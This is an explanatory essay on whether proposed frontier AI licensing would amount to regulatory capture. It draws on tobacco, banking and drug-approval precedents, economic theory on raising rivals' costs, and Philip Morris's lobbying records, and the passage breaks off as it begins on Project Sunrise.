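# Incumbent-backed regulation in tobacco, banking and pharmaceuticals as precedents for AI capture worries

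## The capture worry and the three historical cases

Under proposals for frontier AI licensing, a company would need government permission to develop or release one of the most capable AI models. Supporters see licensing as a safeguard against dangerous systems. Critics answer that it would mostly protect the companies that already lead the field, and they often cite three American laws: the 2009 tobacco law (which the country's largest cigarette maker supported), the 2010 banking reform, and the 1962 drug amendments. Their charge is regulatory capture, which means steering rules or a regulator towards the interests of the regulated industry, or part of it, and away from the public's.

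The worry that AI regulation would serve incumbents is about as old as the proposal to license AI. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, called for an agency to grant and revoke licenses for AI systems, and the magazine Reason described the result as "cozy crony capitalism". By the autumn of 2026 writers on the left and the right were making similar arguments about OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thought Donald Trump foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but warned against leaving the solution to those two companies. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argued that unless Anthropic's revenue keeps accelerating, the company cannot afford to see AI's "effective oligopoly" end.

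### What a license would do to competition

Most products can be sold without prior approval. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) explains that under a licensing system, a product or activity is unlawful until the applicant has made the case for it. An early proposal by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA*, would require a license to deploy a frontier AI model widely and perhaps also to develop one. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the set of models needing a license would change over time. Anderljung and colleagues named drug manufacturing and banking, which critics cite as precedents for capture, among the industries that already use licensing.

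A government can also create something close to licensing without a licensing law. A White House order of June 2026 set up voluntary tests of frontier models. The government then used export controls against two Anthropic models, and Anthropic took them offline until it had negotiated their return. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) calls this "a licensing system in disguise". Londoño also opposes formal pre-approval, expecting it to lead to capture, but considers the informal kind worse in some respects because it has no published standard or route of appeal.

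A firm's compliance cost is whatever it spends to meet a rule, including staff, testing, paperwork, fees and delay. Much of that is a fixed cost, which does not grow with output. If an audit costs $5 million, a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue spends 0.05% of it on the audit, while a start-up with $10 million spends half. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), Erick Erickson's column in The Alpena News, centers on this difference. An incumbent, a firm already established in a market and here usually one of the largest, absorbs an audit easily. Liability for harm is different, in Erickson's view, because it grows with what a product does. Erickson finds it telling that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked Congress in September 2026 for transparency and outside audits but did not mention product liability. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, makes the same distinction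 and prefers product liability to an approval regime as a way to discipline the companies, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

The objection is hardest to answer when it doesn't depend on motive. Even if every executive who asks for licensing sincerely fears what AI could do, the fixed cost remains, and the agency still has too few people who understand the technology. It therefore has to learn from the firms that do, and those firms will naturally recommend the tests and procedures they already use. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes this process and stresses that nobody involved need act in bad faith. An established company also has far more at stake in each detail of a rule than a single voter does. R Street, a free-market think tank, adds that entrepreneurs who have not yet entered the market have even less of a voice.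 It argues that alliances between safety advocates and industry "need not be cynical" for smaller firms and newcomers to end up with the heavier burden. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise describes capture as a process that need not be corrupt.

Even *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes a scheme for approving frontier models, acknowledges earlier warnings that approval may "concentrate development amongst large organizations". How far it would do so depends heavily on how the rules are drafted. Grandfathering, which means exempting products or firms already on the market, would favour incumbents further. A size threshold, which is a level of assets, revenue, spending or computing power above which a rule applies, could reduce their advantage. Erickson expects the opposite, that under a federal approval process based on model size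 Anthropic would clear the threshold and start-ups would not. But a rule based on size would normally exempt small models. It would most threaten mid-sized challengers, which are big enough to need approval but have much less money than the leaders.

Having fewer competitors would be a real harm, but it would not by itself be capture. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. A rule that companies wanted is therefore not capture if it serves the public, and neither is a bad rule that no company lobbied for. Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, sees enormous potential for capture in AI safety, and also defines it as a wrong, in which powerful organizations use regulation to enrich themselves unjustly.

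As Wei and colleagues note, most commentators on AI use "capture" in a narrower sense, to mean incumbents backing strict rules to shut out newcomers. The idea goes back to the economist George Stigler, who wrote in 1971 that as a rule "regulation is acquired by the industry". Companies can also lobby for rules that are too weak. Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in early 2024 with AI policy experts, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose models, and a majority worried more about weak rules or no rules at all. The sample is small and predates the licensing bills of 2026, but it is a reason not to assume that industry influence always pushes towards stricter law.

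### Three American laws

Tobacco is the only one of the three cases with good records of the leading firm backing the law over many years. Critics usually cite the banking and drug laws only for their effects, but harm to small firms does not show that large firms asked for the laws.

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over the manufacture, advertising and sale of cigarettes and smokeless tobacco. The agency had tried to regulate them without a new law in 1996, with a rule meant to reduce smoking by minors, but the Supreme Court struck the rule down five to four in 2000. According to *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products* (Redhead and Burrows, 2008), the Court reasoned that the existing statute bars products not shown to be safe and effective, so an FDA with power over cigarettes would have had to ban them, which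 Congress plainly did not intend. The agency therefore needed a new law. Lawmakers negotiated the bill at length, weighing the interests of public health groups against those of Philip Morris, the leading cigarette company. *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (McDaniel and Malone, 2005) describes the company as "aggressively pursuing" FDA regulation from 2000 onwards. Critics later complained, as in the subtitle of the law review article *Thank You for Regulating* (2014), that Philip Morris's embrace of regulation helps the company and harms the agency.

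The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act of 2010 was a response to the financial crisis that began in 2007. To profit from mortgage-backed securities, lenders had been issuing mortgages that borrowers could not possibly repay, and the collapse of the housing market threw the world economy into turmoil, according to *The Federal General Counsel*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which the act created. Congress wanted a more stable financial system and better protection for consumers. One provision requires lenders to verify that a borrower can repay before offering a mortgage, which means training staff and spending longer on each application. Defenders of small banks objected that these banks were being burdened because of a crisis they had not caused. In *Banking and Finance*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an advocacy group, described the act's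 "crushing burden on community banks", some of which Congress lifted in 2018.

Yet Dodd-Frank never treated all banks alike. The International Center for Law and Economics notes that its stricter standards for systemic risk originally began at $50 billion in assets, and Consumer Financial Protection Bureau supervision of banks at $10 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *An Analysis of the Regulatory Burden on Small Banks* (2015) found that 13 of the 14 major rules banking regulators had issued under the act either exempt small banks or reduce their compliance costs. This makes banking an awkward precedent for the view of capture as large firms writing rules for their rivals, though small banks may have had less capacity to handle the duties that still applied to them.

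The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 tightened premarket approval, which requires a regulator to approve a product before anyone may sell it. Congress had introduced this requirement for new drugs in 1938, after a medicine made with a toxic solvent killed more than 100 people. At first, manufacturers had to show only that a drug was safe. Then thalidomide, a sedative that companies marketed for morning sickness, caused deformities in thousands of babies in Europe. The amendments added a requirement to prove effectiveness and gave the FDA more authority over clinical trials. Marc Law of the University of Vermont recounts this history and the dispute that followed. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the amendments had significantly reduced the flow of new drugs, at a large cost to society. Peter Temin countered in 1980 that much of the decline had happened before 1962. Later research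 found that the approval process had reduced the number of new medicines available. These findings concern how many drugs reached patients. Critics of AI licensing also need evidence that the cost of approval favors large drug companies over small ones.

### Four questions, and what could answer them

Any law that critics offer as a precedent for AI capture raises four separate questions:

1. Did incumbents back the rule?
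2. Did it raise their rivals' costs by more than their own?
3. Did the market change because of it?
4. Did the public gain?

Producers' support for a law does not show whether it benefits the public, as two kinds of food law from the nineteenth century illustrate. Dairy producers wanted to restrict margarine, a cheap substitute for butter, and in 1886 Congress taxed it at two cents a pound and charged its manufacturers $600 a year. Producers of "pure" foods supported general labeling laws, but so did women's groups, who wanted to know what was in the food they bought. Although producers backed both kinds of law, only the labeling laws benefited shoppers much.

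Marc Law concludes that producer support for regulation is not by itself evidence of capture. Where buyers cannot judge quality even after using a product, a rule that assures quality can benefit both the better producers and their customers. The safety of an AI model may well be such a quality, in which case a careful developer could want licensing for reasons that are self-interested and still good for the public.

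California's privacy law of 2018 is a messier case. Legislators passed it in a hurry to head off a stricter ballot initiative. According to *Law Proofing the Future*, industry groups lobbied to shape the bill rather than block it, and large firms could bear the costs more easily than small ones. Users nonetheless gained meaningful rights. The law could therefore be judged a success for incumbents or a gain for users, depending on which of these effects is considered.

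No single kind of evidence covers all four questions. Economic theory can show when a firm would profit from a rule that also costs it money, but it cannot show that any firm did. Internal documents and lobbying records are the best guide to who backed a rule and why, but they are rare. A public archive holds tobacco companies' papers, but most information about industry influence on AI policy is private, so Wei and colleagues relied on interviews. And a memo written before a law passed can record only what a company hoped the law would do.

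A statute's text shows who must do what and who is exempt. Market data show how sales and the number of firms changed afterwards, but not whether the law caused the change. The United States, for example, had 18,083 banks in 1986 and 6,509 in 2014, a year in which no new bank received a charter. Those figures alone don't show that Dodd-Frank caused the decline. The number had already dropped to 9,904 by 2000, a decade before the act. The Congressional Research Service found that mergers accounted for most of the decline after 2000. It suggested that several forces besides regulation drove the consolidation, including the end of limits on banking across state lines and the growing importance of information technology.

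Researchers use historical and cross-country comparisons to try to estimate what would have happened without the rule, based on either the trend before it or a country that had no such rule. Peltzman and Temin's disagreement shows how much the results can depend on the choice of baseline.

Cost surveys are the natural way to find out whether small firms paid more relative to their size. Their figures are less reliable than they look, because banks do not track compliance costs scattered across their operations, and bankers who hope for regulatory relief have some reason to overestimate. Cost surveys also leave out benefits. The Congressional Research Service therefore distinguishes regulatory burden, which every rule imposes, from undue burden, where costs exceed benefits or the same benefits could be achieved at lower cost.

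Public gain is the hardest of the four to establish, since the main benefit of a safety rule is harm that never happens. For AI, experts don't even agree on what to measure. Those interviewed by Wei and colleagues named 14 goals for regulation. Nearly all of them mentioned preventing harm, but the list also included innovation, privacy and competitiveness, and a licensing law could easily advance one of these while setting back another.

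## Economic theory: when a firm gains from a rule that costs it money

A company may ask for a rule that costs it money because it believes in the rule, or because it expects the rule to bring in more than it costs. Since the early 1970s, economists have worked out the conditions under which such a rule can raise a company's profits, and those conditions are fairly hard to meet.

### Why an industry might prefer rules to cash

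When George Stigler wrote *The theory of economic regulation*, the United States limited oil imports by quota, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. Stigler reckoned that $2.5 billion in cash would have suited the industry just as well, and asked why such a powerful industry had not sought it. His answer was that refiners would have had to share a subsidy with every new firm that entered refining, until little remained for the original ones. A limit on who may sell avoids this problem by keeping new firms out.

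Stigler generalized from the case, hypothesizing that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938, and that federal control over deposit insurance had cut the rate of new bank openings by 60%. Industries also seek subsidies, curbs on substitute products and government price-fixing. Critics of AI licensing often cite Stigler because licensing is a form of entry control.

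Voters could in principle block rules that favor an industry, but they have far less at stake in any one rule than the industry does, and the industry can offer a political party votes, money and campaign workers. A politician who refuses such rules to ten large industries gives all ten a reason to back someone else.

Stigler's theory is about industries, not the largest firm in each. He expected politics to treat small firms better than the market does. For example, under the first oil import quotas, the smallest refiners received import rights equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, while the largest received 3.8%. The Dodd-Frank Act's exemptions for small banks fit this pattern fairly well.

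Stigler's evidence was thin. He predicted that states would license an occupation earlier where its members were more numerous and more concentrated in cities. Across 11 occupations, every statistically significant result pointed the way he expected, but more than half of the results were not significant, and he called them "not robust". Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, add that states may have licensed an occupation first where it had the most customers to protect, which would also explain the favorable results. They note that within about a decade the government had deregulated airlines and trucking, which is odd if regulation mainly serves the regulated, and had adopted extensive environmental rules that industry opposed. Stigler's claim that regulation serves the industry "as a rule" is therefore too strong. His more modest idea, that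 a firm can want regulation because it is profitable, has held up better.

### Raising rivals' costs

A quota or a ban on new airlines costs the existing firms nothing, but a firm can also profit from a rule that raises its own costs. The economists Salop and Scheffman (1983) explained how in *Raising Rivals' Costs*. They compared raising a rival's costs with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its competitors give up. Predatory pricing is expensive because the large firm loses money faster than its smaller victim, and any reward comes later. When a rival's costs rise, the rival soon cuts its output and the large firm can charge more straight away. The rival need not leave the market, a point Salop and Scheffman (1987) made again with a more general model in *Cost-Raising Strategies*.

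The 1983 model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors, each too small to affect the price. The fringe sells whatever quantity is profitable at the going price. The dominant firm serves the remaining customers, whose demand economists call its residual demand. If a rule raises everyone's costs, the fringe supplies less at any given price. This leaves more customers for the dominant firm, which can then charge more for the same quantity. It gains if the increase in price is larger than the increase in its average cost.

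How far the price can rise depends on the market. If the dominant firm keeps its output fixed, the model implies:

price increase = c × (1 − m)s ÷ [(1 − m)s + d]

Here c is the increase in the fringe's marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, and m is the dominant firm's market share. The elasticities s and d are the percentages by which fringe output grows and buyers' purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. If a dominant firm has 60% of the market, s is 2 and d is 0.5, a rule that adds $1 to the fringe's marginal cost can raise the price by about $0.62. The dominant firm profits as long as its own average cost rises by less than that. If buyers are more sensitive to price, with d of 2, the price increase drops to $0.29. The increase is also smaller when the dominant firm has a larger market share, because less fringe output remains to lose. With a 90% share and the original elasticities,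 it is again $0.29.

One of Salop and Scheffman's examples is a product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the leader almost nothing. Another, which involves no government, is an industry-wide wage agreement in American mining. On one economist's reading of an antitrust case, the agreement raised costs more for small firms that relied on labor than for large firms that relied on machinery.

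In the model, a firm can gain from a costly rule without anyone else losing. Small firms' costs rise, but so does the price they sell at, and in some markets the higher price more than covers the added cost. Buyers usually lose, but they can gain if the rule improves the product so much that they want more of it even at the higher price. A safety rule could conceivably improve a product that much.

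### A rule that costs every firm $5 million

All of this works through marginal cost, but much of the cost of a license is fixed. Fixed costs fall hardest on small firms, as critics of AI licensing say, but that does not by itself raise a large firm's profits.

Suppose a rule costs every firm in a market $5 million a year. That is $0.50 a unit for a firm that sells 10 million units and $10 a unit for a firm that sells 500,000. A small firm that made less than $10 profit on each unit now loses money. If the small firms leave and the price rises by $0.80 while the large firm's sales stay the same, the large firm takes in an extra $8 million a year, which leaves it $3 million better off after the cost of complying. At constant sales, the price has to rise by more than $0.50 for the large firm to gain. A rise of $0.30 would leave it $2 million worse off, unless it also picked up enough of the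 departed firms' customers to cover the shortfall.

The firm gains only if the small firms leave. A fixed cost doesn't change a firm's most profitable price, because it affects neither the revenue from another sale nor the cost of supplying it. If that price was $20 before the rule, it is still $20 afterwards, as long as the competition is the same.

| What happens | Change in price | Large firm's yearly gain or loss |
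|---|---|---|
| Small firms leave | +$0.80 | +$3 million |
| Small firms pay and stay | none | −$5 million |
| The rule exempts small firms, which stay | none | −$5 million |
| Small firms leave, but sellers outside the rule's reach limit the price rise | +$0.20 | −$3 million |

Small firms might stay in the market despite the rule's cost because they sell a specialized product at a high margin, or because their investors will cover losses for years in the hope of a large payoff, as happens with many technology start-ups. If the rule exempts small firms, it won't drive them out, and the large firm will pay a compliance cost that they avoid.

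Stigler thought it impossible to regulate only one part of an occupation's market, because buyers could turn to sellers beyond the rule's reach. If junior executives in one state organized to raise their pay, employers would hire from other states. For AI, the obvious outside supply is models from abroad, especially open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A licensing law that drove out American start-ups but left customers free to use those models might raise the leading companies' costs while leaving them very little room to raise prices.

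A rule can also benefit a large firm by keeping new firms out. If newcomers would have pushed the price down by $0.80, stopping them is worth the same $8 million to the large firm, even though the price doesn't change and no firm visibly leaves. One-off costs matter most here. A firm that has already paid for a license cannot recover the money by closing, so the expense gives it no reason to leave, but a firm deciding whether to enter has to count the full cost.

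A firm can gain from a costly rule even if it is no larger than its rivals. Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, showed that in a wide range of standard models a firm can profit from a fixed cost that falls on it as heavily as on its rivals, or more heavily. In a textbook model where firms compete by choosing how much to produce, two identical firms might each earn $16 million a year before fixed costs of $10 million, leaving each with a profit of $6 million. Either would earn $36 million before fixed costs if it had the market to itself. A rule that adds $6 million to each firm's fixed costs reduces both profits to zero. If one firm then leaves, the other earns $36 million, pays $16 million and keeps $20 million, more than three times its original profit. The remaining firm would still gain as long as the rule cost it less than $20 million.

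Hviid and Olczak argue that if two firms are identical, the one that pushed for the extra cost can expect its rival to leave. A firm planning to quit would never have pushed for the cost, so the rival should conclude that the first firm means to stay. That seems a lot to infer from a lobbying campaign. In practice the firm with more money in the bank would probably outlast the other, so size would still matter. The model also assumes that the firm can bring about the cost increase it wants, but no company has that much control over what a legislature passes.

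Hviid and Olczak also find that a less efficient firm can push out a more efficient one if the gap between them is not too wide, in which case the public loses both the better producer and the competition. A firm with a head start in its market will accept only a smaller cost to exclude a rival, because it already does well enough with the rival present. They warn regulators that a company which appears to argue against its own interest may be hoping for fewer competitors. They also mention that fixed costs can raise prices even if no firm leaves the market. In a laboratory experiment with large fixed costs, participants began signaling prices to one another, apparently so that all could stay profitable.

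### Did factory rules work this way?

Bartel and Thomas (1985), in *Predation through Regulation*, looked for these effects in American manufacturing between 1974 and 1978. They studied the workplace rules of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the pollution rules of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They separated a rule's direct effect, mainly the firm's cost of complying, from its indirect effect, the advantage a firm gets when the rule costs its competitors more.

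An indirect effect can arise because compliance is cheaper for some firms or because the regulator treats others more strictly. Earlier research had found both. Small plants paid more per unit of output to comply. OSHA also inspected small and non-union plants more heavily per worker, although the difference by size had largely disappeared by 1978. The EPA held new plants to tighter standards than old ones, a kind of grandfathering that helped the older industrial states of the Northeast and Midwest against the South and West.

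Bartel and Thomas estimated how wages and the return on assets in each industry changed with the burden of regulation, which they measured by OSHA fines and spending on pollution control. They found that the effect depended on the size of plants, the share of workers with union contracts, and the share of jobs in the Northeast and Midwest. Regulation lowered wages in industries of small, non-union plants in the South and West, and raised them in industries of large, unionized plants in the Northeast and Midwest. Going from the lowest to the highest share of jobs in those northern regions added 5.4% to the effect on wages and 8.7% to the effect on returns. They concluded that large, unionized northern firms were gaining at the expense of small, non-union southern ones.

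Bartel and Thomas's evidence that regulation helps big firms is the weakest part of their study, though people often cite the study as proof of it. Larger plant size raised profits only slightly, and the benefit faded at about 205 workers. With unionization and location at their averages, the estimated effect of regulation on profits was negative at every plant size they reported. Unionization and location mattered more than plant size. Bartel and Thomas partly blamed poor profit data for these results, and suggested that workers may have taken most of the windfall in higher wages. Their figures also describe whole industries, so they inferred the transfer from small firms to large ones within an industry rather than observing it.

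Bartel and Thomas also described their argument as incomplete because they did not try to show that the rules harmed consumers, which is necessary to call a rule predatory. Showing this for safety and pollution rules would mean weighing the higher prices against safer workplaces and cleaner air.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

If some firms gain from costly rules, we should find them defending those rules. Bruce Yandle reported finding this in *Bootleggers and Baptists*. In the late 1970s he reviewed proposed federal regulations for the Council on Wage and Price Stability, expecting to teach regulators some economics and to find businesses grateful for the help. But many of the regulators already knew the economics, and some industry representatives feared that the reviewers would succeed in getting rid of expensive rules.

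The phrase in Yandle's title refers to laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them because the closures removed their legal competition for a day. The Baptists gave the laws a respectable public purpose, so the bootleggers could profit without offering one. Yandle later called the theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, though by then scholars had applied it to subjects as different as antitrust and the North American trade agreement.

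Yandle also noticed that regulators like simple, uniform rules. Such rules are easy to enforce, leave less room for mistakes and appear fair. They are also the most likely to cost a firm with 500,000 sales as much as a firm with 10 million. A regulator can therefore choose a rule that suits the largest firms without wanting to help them.

The analogy fits AI licensing imperfectly. A bootlegger already operates outside the law and Sunday closing costs him nothing, whereas an AI company that asks for licensing would need a license itself. The nearest equivalent to the bootlegger would be a developer whom the licensing law could not reach. The analogy describes the coalition better, because safety advocates and leading companies can want the same bill for different reasons. But a bootlegger's support is little evidence of whether a law is good, since the Baptists may have been right about Sunday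 drinking.

### How a neutral regulator could favor large firms

In *Protection without Capture* (2004), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter built a model in which large, established firms get faster approvals even when the regulator treats all firms alike politically. He argued that it is a mistake to follow Stigler's advice and infer what a policy's makers intended from who gains by it. On his argument, small firms doing worse under a regulator is not enough to show that it meant to favor large ones.

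The regulator in the model resembles the FDA. It wants to keep its reputation for protecting the public, and it cannot undo an approval, because recalling a dangerous product would not repair the damage to that reputation. Each month of review brings more evidence about how dangerous the product is, but delay has a downside, since waiting patients may complain to politicians. The regulator's best policy is to keep reviewing until its estimate of the danger falls below a threshold. The threshold is strict early on, because there is still a lot to learn, and relaxes as the uncertainty shrinks, though some products never meet it.

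Established firms benefit first from familiarity. How dangerous a new drug is depends partly on the drug and partly on how careful its maker is. A regulator that has seen many products from a company has a good idea of how careful it is and only has to learn about the drug. For example, if uncertainty is measured as a variance and the drug and the maker each contribute 1, a drug from an unknown firm starts with a variance of 2 and one from a thoroughly familiar firm with a variance of 1. Evidence adds to precision, which is 1 divided by the variance, so the unknown firm starts at 0.5 and the familiar one at 1. If a year of review adds 1 to precision, the unknown firm needs six months to reach the familiar firm's starting point. In Carpenter's model, this head start can outweigh a worse than average safety record if the record is not too bad and the approval comes early enough.

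Entering a market early is a separate advantage, because patients press harder for a drug when they have no treatment that works. If 100,000 people have a disease and each new drug helps 40% of those who take it, the first drug helps 40,000 people. The second, equally effective, helps 24,000 of the remaining 60,000, and the third helps 14,400 of the remaining 36,000. The regulator has less reason to hurry with each new drug, and the largest drop comes between the first and the second. Large companies tend to enter new markets first and so get the quickest reviews. Later drugs can face longer reviews even when they are somewhat better.

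Delay also hurts small firms more. A company with dozens of products can wait another year for one approval, while a start-up with a single product may run out of money.

None of this rules out capture. In the model, political influence adds to the advantage of entering early, so both could affect the same agency's decisions. Carpenter argues that a size advantage fits either explanation and suggests ways to tell them apart. For example, if familiarity is the cause, the advantage of large firms should shrink or vanish among firms with the same number of past applications. Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, found more support in FDA records for familiarity and early entry than for political clout.

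The model has its own weaknesses. It takes the flow of applications as given, but a strict regulator discourages some firms from applying. It also assumes that the agency never loses expertise, although experienced reviewers retire or leave. Its explanation of early entry depends on organized patients, and it isn't obvious who would play their role in AI. The advantage of familiarity would probably carry over to AI more easily. An agency that licensed frontier models would deal repeatedly with the same few companies and would soon know their methods far better than a first-time applicant's, even if it were shielded from lobbyists.

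### What a company's support can mean

If a large company publicly backs the $5 million rule, the rule may still be a good one that serves both the company and its customers. Carrigan and Coglianese complain that Stigler gave this possibility too little attention. Sam Peltzman, the economist who criticized the 1962 drug amendments, later reached a related position. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he accepts that a rule can do good on balance for health or safety and still weaken competition, with drug approval and Dodd-Frank as examples.

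The rule may equally be a bad one. The large firm's $3 million gain depends on the price rising by $0.80, which can happen whether or not the rule prevents any injuries.

A company may also support a rule it dislikes because it fears a worse one. If it expects a law that would cost it $12 million a year, it has reason to support a milder one in its place that costs $5 million. It saves $7 million a year even if every competitor stays in business and the price doesn't change. Industry groups had a similar motive when they lobbied over California's 2018 privacy law, since a stricter ballot initiative was looming.

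Firms can also come to support a rule after they have complied with it. The large textile firms stopped asking for changes to OSHA's cotton dust standard once they met it, according to the economist W. Kip Viscusi, whom Carpenter quotes. They had already bought the equipment, and any newcomer would have to buy it too. A firm in that position may fight a rule when it is new and defend it ten years later without changing its view of whether the rule is worth having.

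These cases differ in what the company expected to happen without the rule. Economists have to assume this expectation in their models, and companies rarely disclose it when they publicly support a rule.

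## Internal documents and lobbying records: who backed the rules

Lawsuits forced the big American cigarette makers to release millions of pages of internal papers. Philip Morris's memos, polls and speeches show in unusual detail how a market leader sought regulation. Large banks and drug manufacturers have never had to release files on that scale, so the evidence of what they wanted comes mostly from testimony, trade-association campaigns and public remarks.

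### Philip Morris changes sides

Philip Morris began to reconsider its position while it was still fighting the FDA in court. In 1997 it joined the other large manufacturers in a proposed settlement with state attorneys general that would have given the agency limited authority over tobacco. Congress never approved the deal, and a stricter Senate bill failed in 1998. That October, according to McDaniel and Malone, the company's staff began discussing a new policy on regulation.

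Mark Berlind, a company lawyer, wrote a 23-page paper the same year. He saw, as the Supreme Court did two years later, that existing law might oblige the FDA to ban cigarettes if it gained authority over them, and he feared "a new Prohibition". He compared cigarettes with guns, alcohol, gambling and fatty foods, and found no case in which an unelected agency could ban the product or order major design changes to make it less risky. He recommended that the company seek a law that treated cigarettes similarly, under which the government would inform smokers and make sure that manufacturers added no further dangers, and adults could go on smoking. Landman, a researcher on tobacco documents who published extracts from the paper, read it as a plan to preserve the status quo.

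Philip Morris announced in late February 2000 that it was open to some regulation, a few weeks before the Supreme Court ruled in the industry's favor. Health groups were suspicious, and five of them challenged the company to support the FDA provisions of the 1998 Senate bill, which included the power to reduce or eliminate harmful components of cigarettes (Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, *Public Health Groups Call on Philip Morris to Support Meaningful FDA Regulation*, 2000).

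Philip Morris wanted narrower regulation. In a March 2001 white paper, it opposed letting the FDA make cigarettes taste unappealing or remove all their nicotine, and it wanted to keep describing some brands as "light". It insisted that any bill preserve a federal provision that shielded manufacturers from some lawsuits under state law. When John Scruggs, its chief lobbyist, learned that Senator Bill Frist's staff were drafting a bill without that provision, he told them the company would do everything in its power to kill the bill.

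The company's law firm drafted model legislation, and the company gave members of Congress language for their bills. By 2001 it preferred a revised bill from Frist and a narrower one from Representative Tom Davis, both Republicans, but it did not want to appear to be dictating terms to Congress. Steve Parrish, its head of corporate affairs, told the Washington Post that the company did not back the Davis bill. Meanwhile, its public relations firm appears to have drafted Davis's talking points and his letter asking colleagues for support.

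Both bills failed. In June 2001, with Democrats now narrowly in control of the Senate, Scruggs recommended seeking a compromise with Edward Kennedy, who could bring the health groups along. The company reportedly negotiated with the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids in 2003. In 2004 it endorsed a bill by Kennedy and the Republican Mike DeWine, the first to win the support of both Philip Morris and the main health groups. The Senate passed it, but House and Senate negotiators dropped it. McDaniel and Malone thought the company probably knew they would, in which case it lost nothing by endorsing the bill. But Givel observed that Philip Morris and the health groups kept supporting similar bills year after year. If the company's support was insincere, it was taking a growing risk that one would pass, and Congress passed the law in 2009.

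Shortly before the final vote, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, charged that Philip Morris staff had written large portions of the bill. The released papers show only that the company did drafting work in 2000 and 2001, when it was promoting the Frist and Davis bills. Many provisions of the Kennedy–DeWine bill, the predecessor of the 2009 law, differed from those bills.

Other tobacco companies opposed the Frist and Davis bills. At least one competitor's lobbyist could not understand what Philip Morris wanted, and called its positions "nuts" in a remark quoted in *Thank You for Regulating*.

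### Why the company wanted a regulator

McDaniel and Malone concluded that Philip Morris sought regulation mainly to repair its public image. They searched a public archive for company documents dated between October 1998 and December 2004. They found more than 18,000, judged about 3,000 relevant, and put these in date order to reconstruct how the policy developed.

There is plenty of evidence for that motive. In a March 2001 speech, Parrish told the board that regulation was part of a larger plan to end the company's isolation by having it seen as a normal, legitimate corporation. A poll that month found that 50% of adults had an unfavorable view of Philip Morris, but only 35% did once they knew that it supported FDA regulation.

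In the same poll, 63% thought that regulation by the FDA "would lead people to believe that cigarettes can be safe", in McDaniel and Malone's wording. Respondents were predicting what other people would think, and "can be safe" is weaker than "are safe". The result shows that the company had reason to expect regulation to reassure smokers, but not that it wanted regulation for that reason. UCSF's announcement of the research, *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image* (2005), treated the figure as a reason for caution about any bill that Philip Morris found acceptable. The head of the FDA warned Congress in 2007 that the public might come to believe cigarettes were safe.

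The files also give good support to the view that Philip Morris backed regulation to protect itself from lawsuits. In 1998 it and three other companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years, and *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* attributes the company's change of tactics in the late 1990s to its legal losses as well as to public opinion. Scruggs's threat to kill Frist's draft is direct evidence of how much the legal shield mattered. The company later cited its support for regulation as proof that it had changed its ways when defending itself against a federal racketeering suit, but that only shows that the policy was useful in court once the company had adopted it.

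Parrish also gave the directors a political reason. The company thought some regulation was inevitable and expected better terms from the Republican Congress of 2001 than from a later Democratic one. Executives made this argument in private as well as in public, so they probably believed it.

Predictability is harder to assess as a motive. In June 2000 the company said publicly that the industry benefits from knowing what the rules are. It then paid for 12 focus groups to test which explanations people would believe, and they found business reasons more plausible than moral ones. An internal memo then made stability, predictability and uniformity part of the company's "core messages". Executives may well have wanted predictable rules, but they were also following the focus group findings when they said so.

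The company also had a commercial interest in the details. It hoped to sell cigarettes with claims of lower risk, and wanted the FDA to judge those products by their benefit to an individual smoker. Health groups wanted the agency to also consider whether the products would lead more people to smoke or fewer to quit.

The files contain very little evidence that Philip Morris sought an advantage over its rivals, which is the motive that matters most to the comparison with AI. McDaniel and Malone quote no document in which the company plans to raise its competitors' costs. Philip Morris did want to look better than its competitors, and it found their opposition useful. One of its lawyers told a congressman that it was good for the other companies to oppose the bill, because nobody would then think the bill was pro-tobacco. This advantage was reputational and political, and Philip Morris could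 have had it even if the law had cost every manufacturer the same per cigarette. *Thank You for Regulating* argues from the bill's provisions that the law could give the company an edge over its competitors, but a firm can benefit from a provision without having lobbied for it for that reason.

### Project Sunrise

In 1995, years before Philip Morris endorsed any FDA bill, its corporate affairs department began Project Sunrise, which it intended to run until 2006. The aim was to keep smoking, and the company, socially acceptable. One part, called "Fair Play", was a strategy to weaken the tobacco control movement by dividing it.

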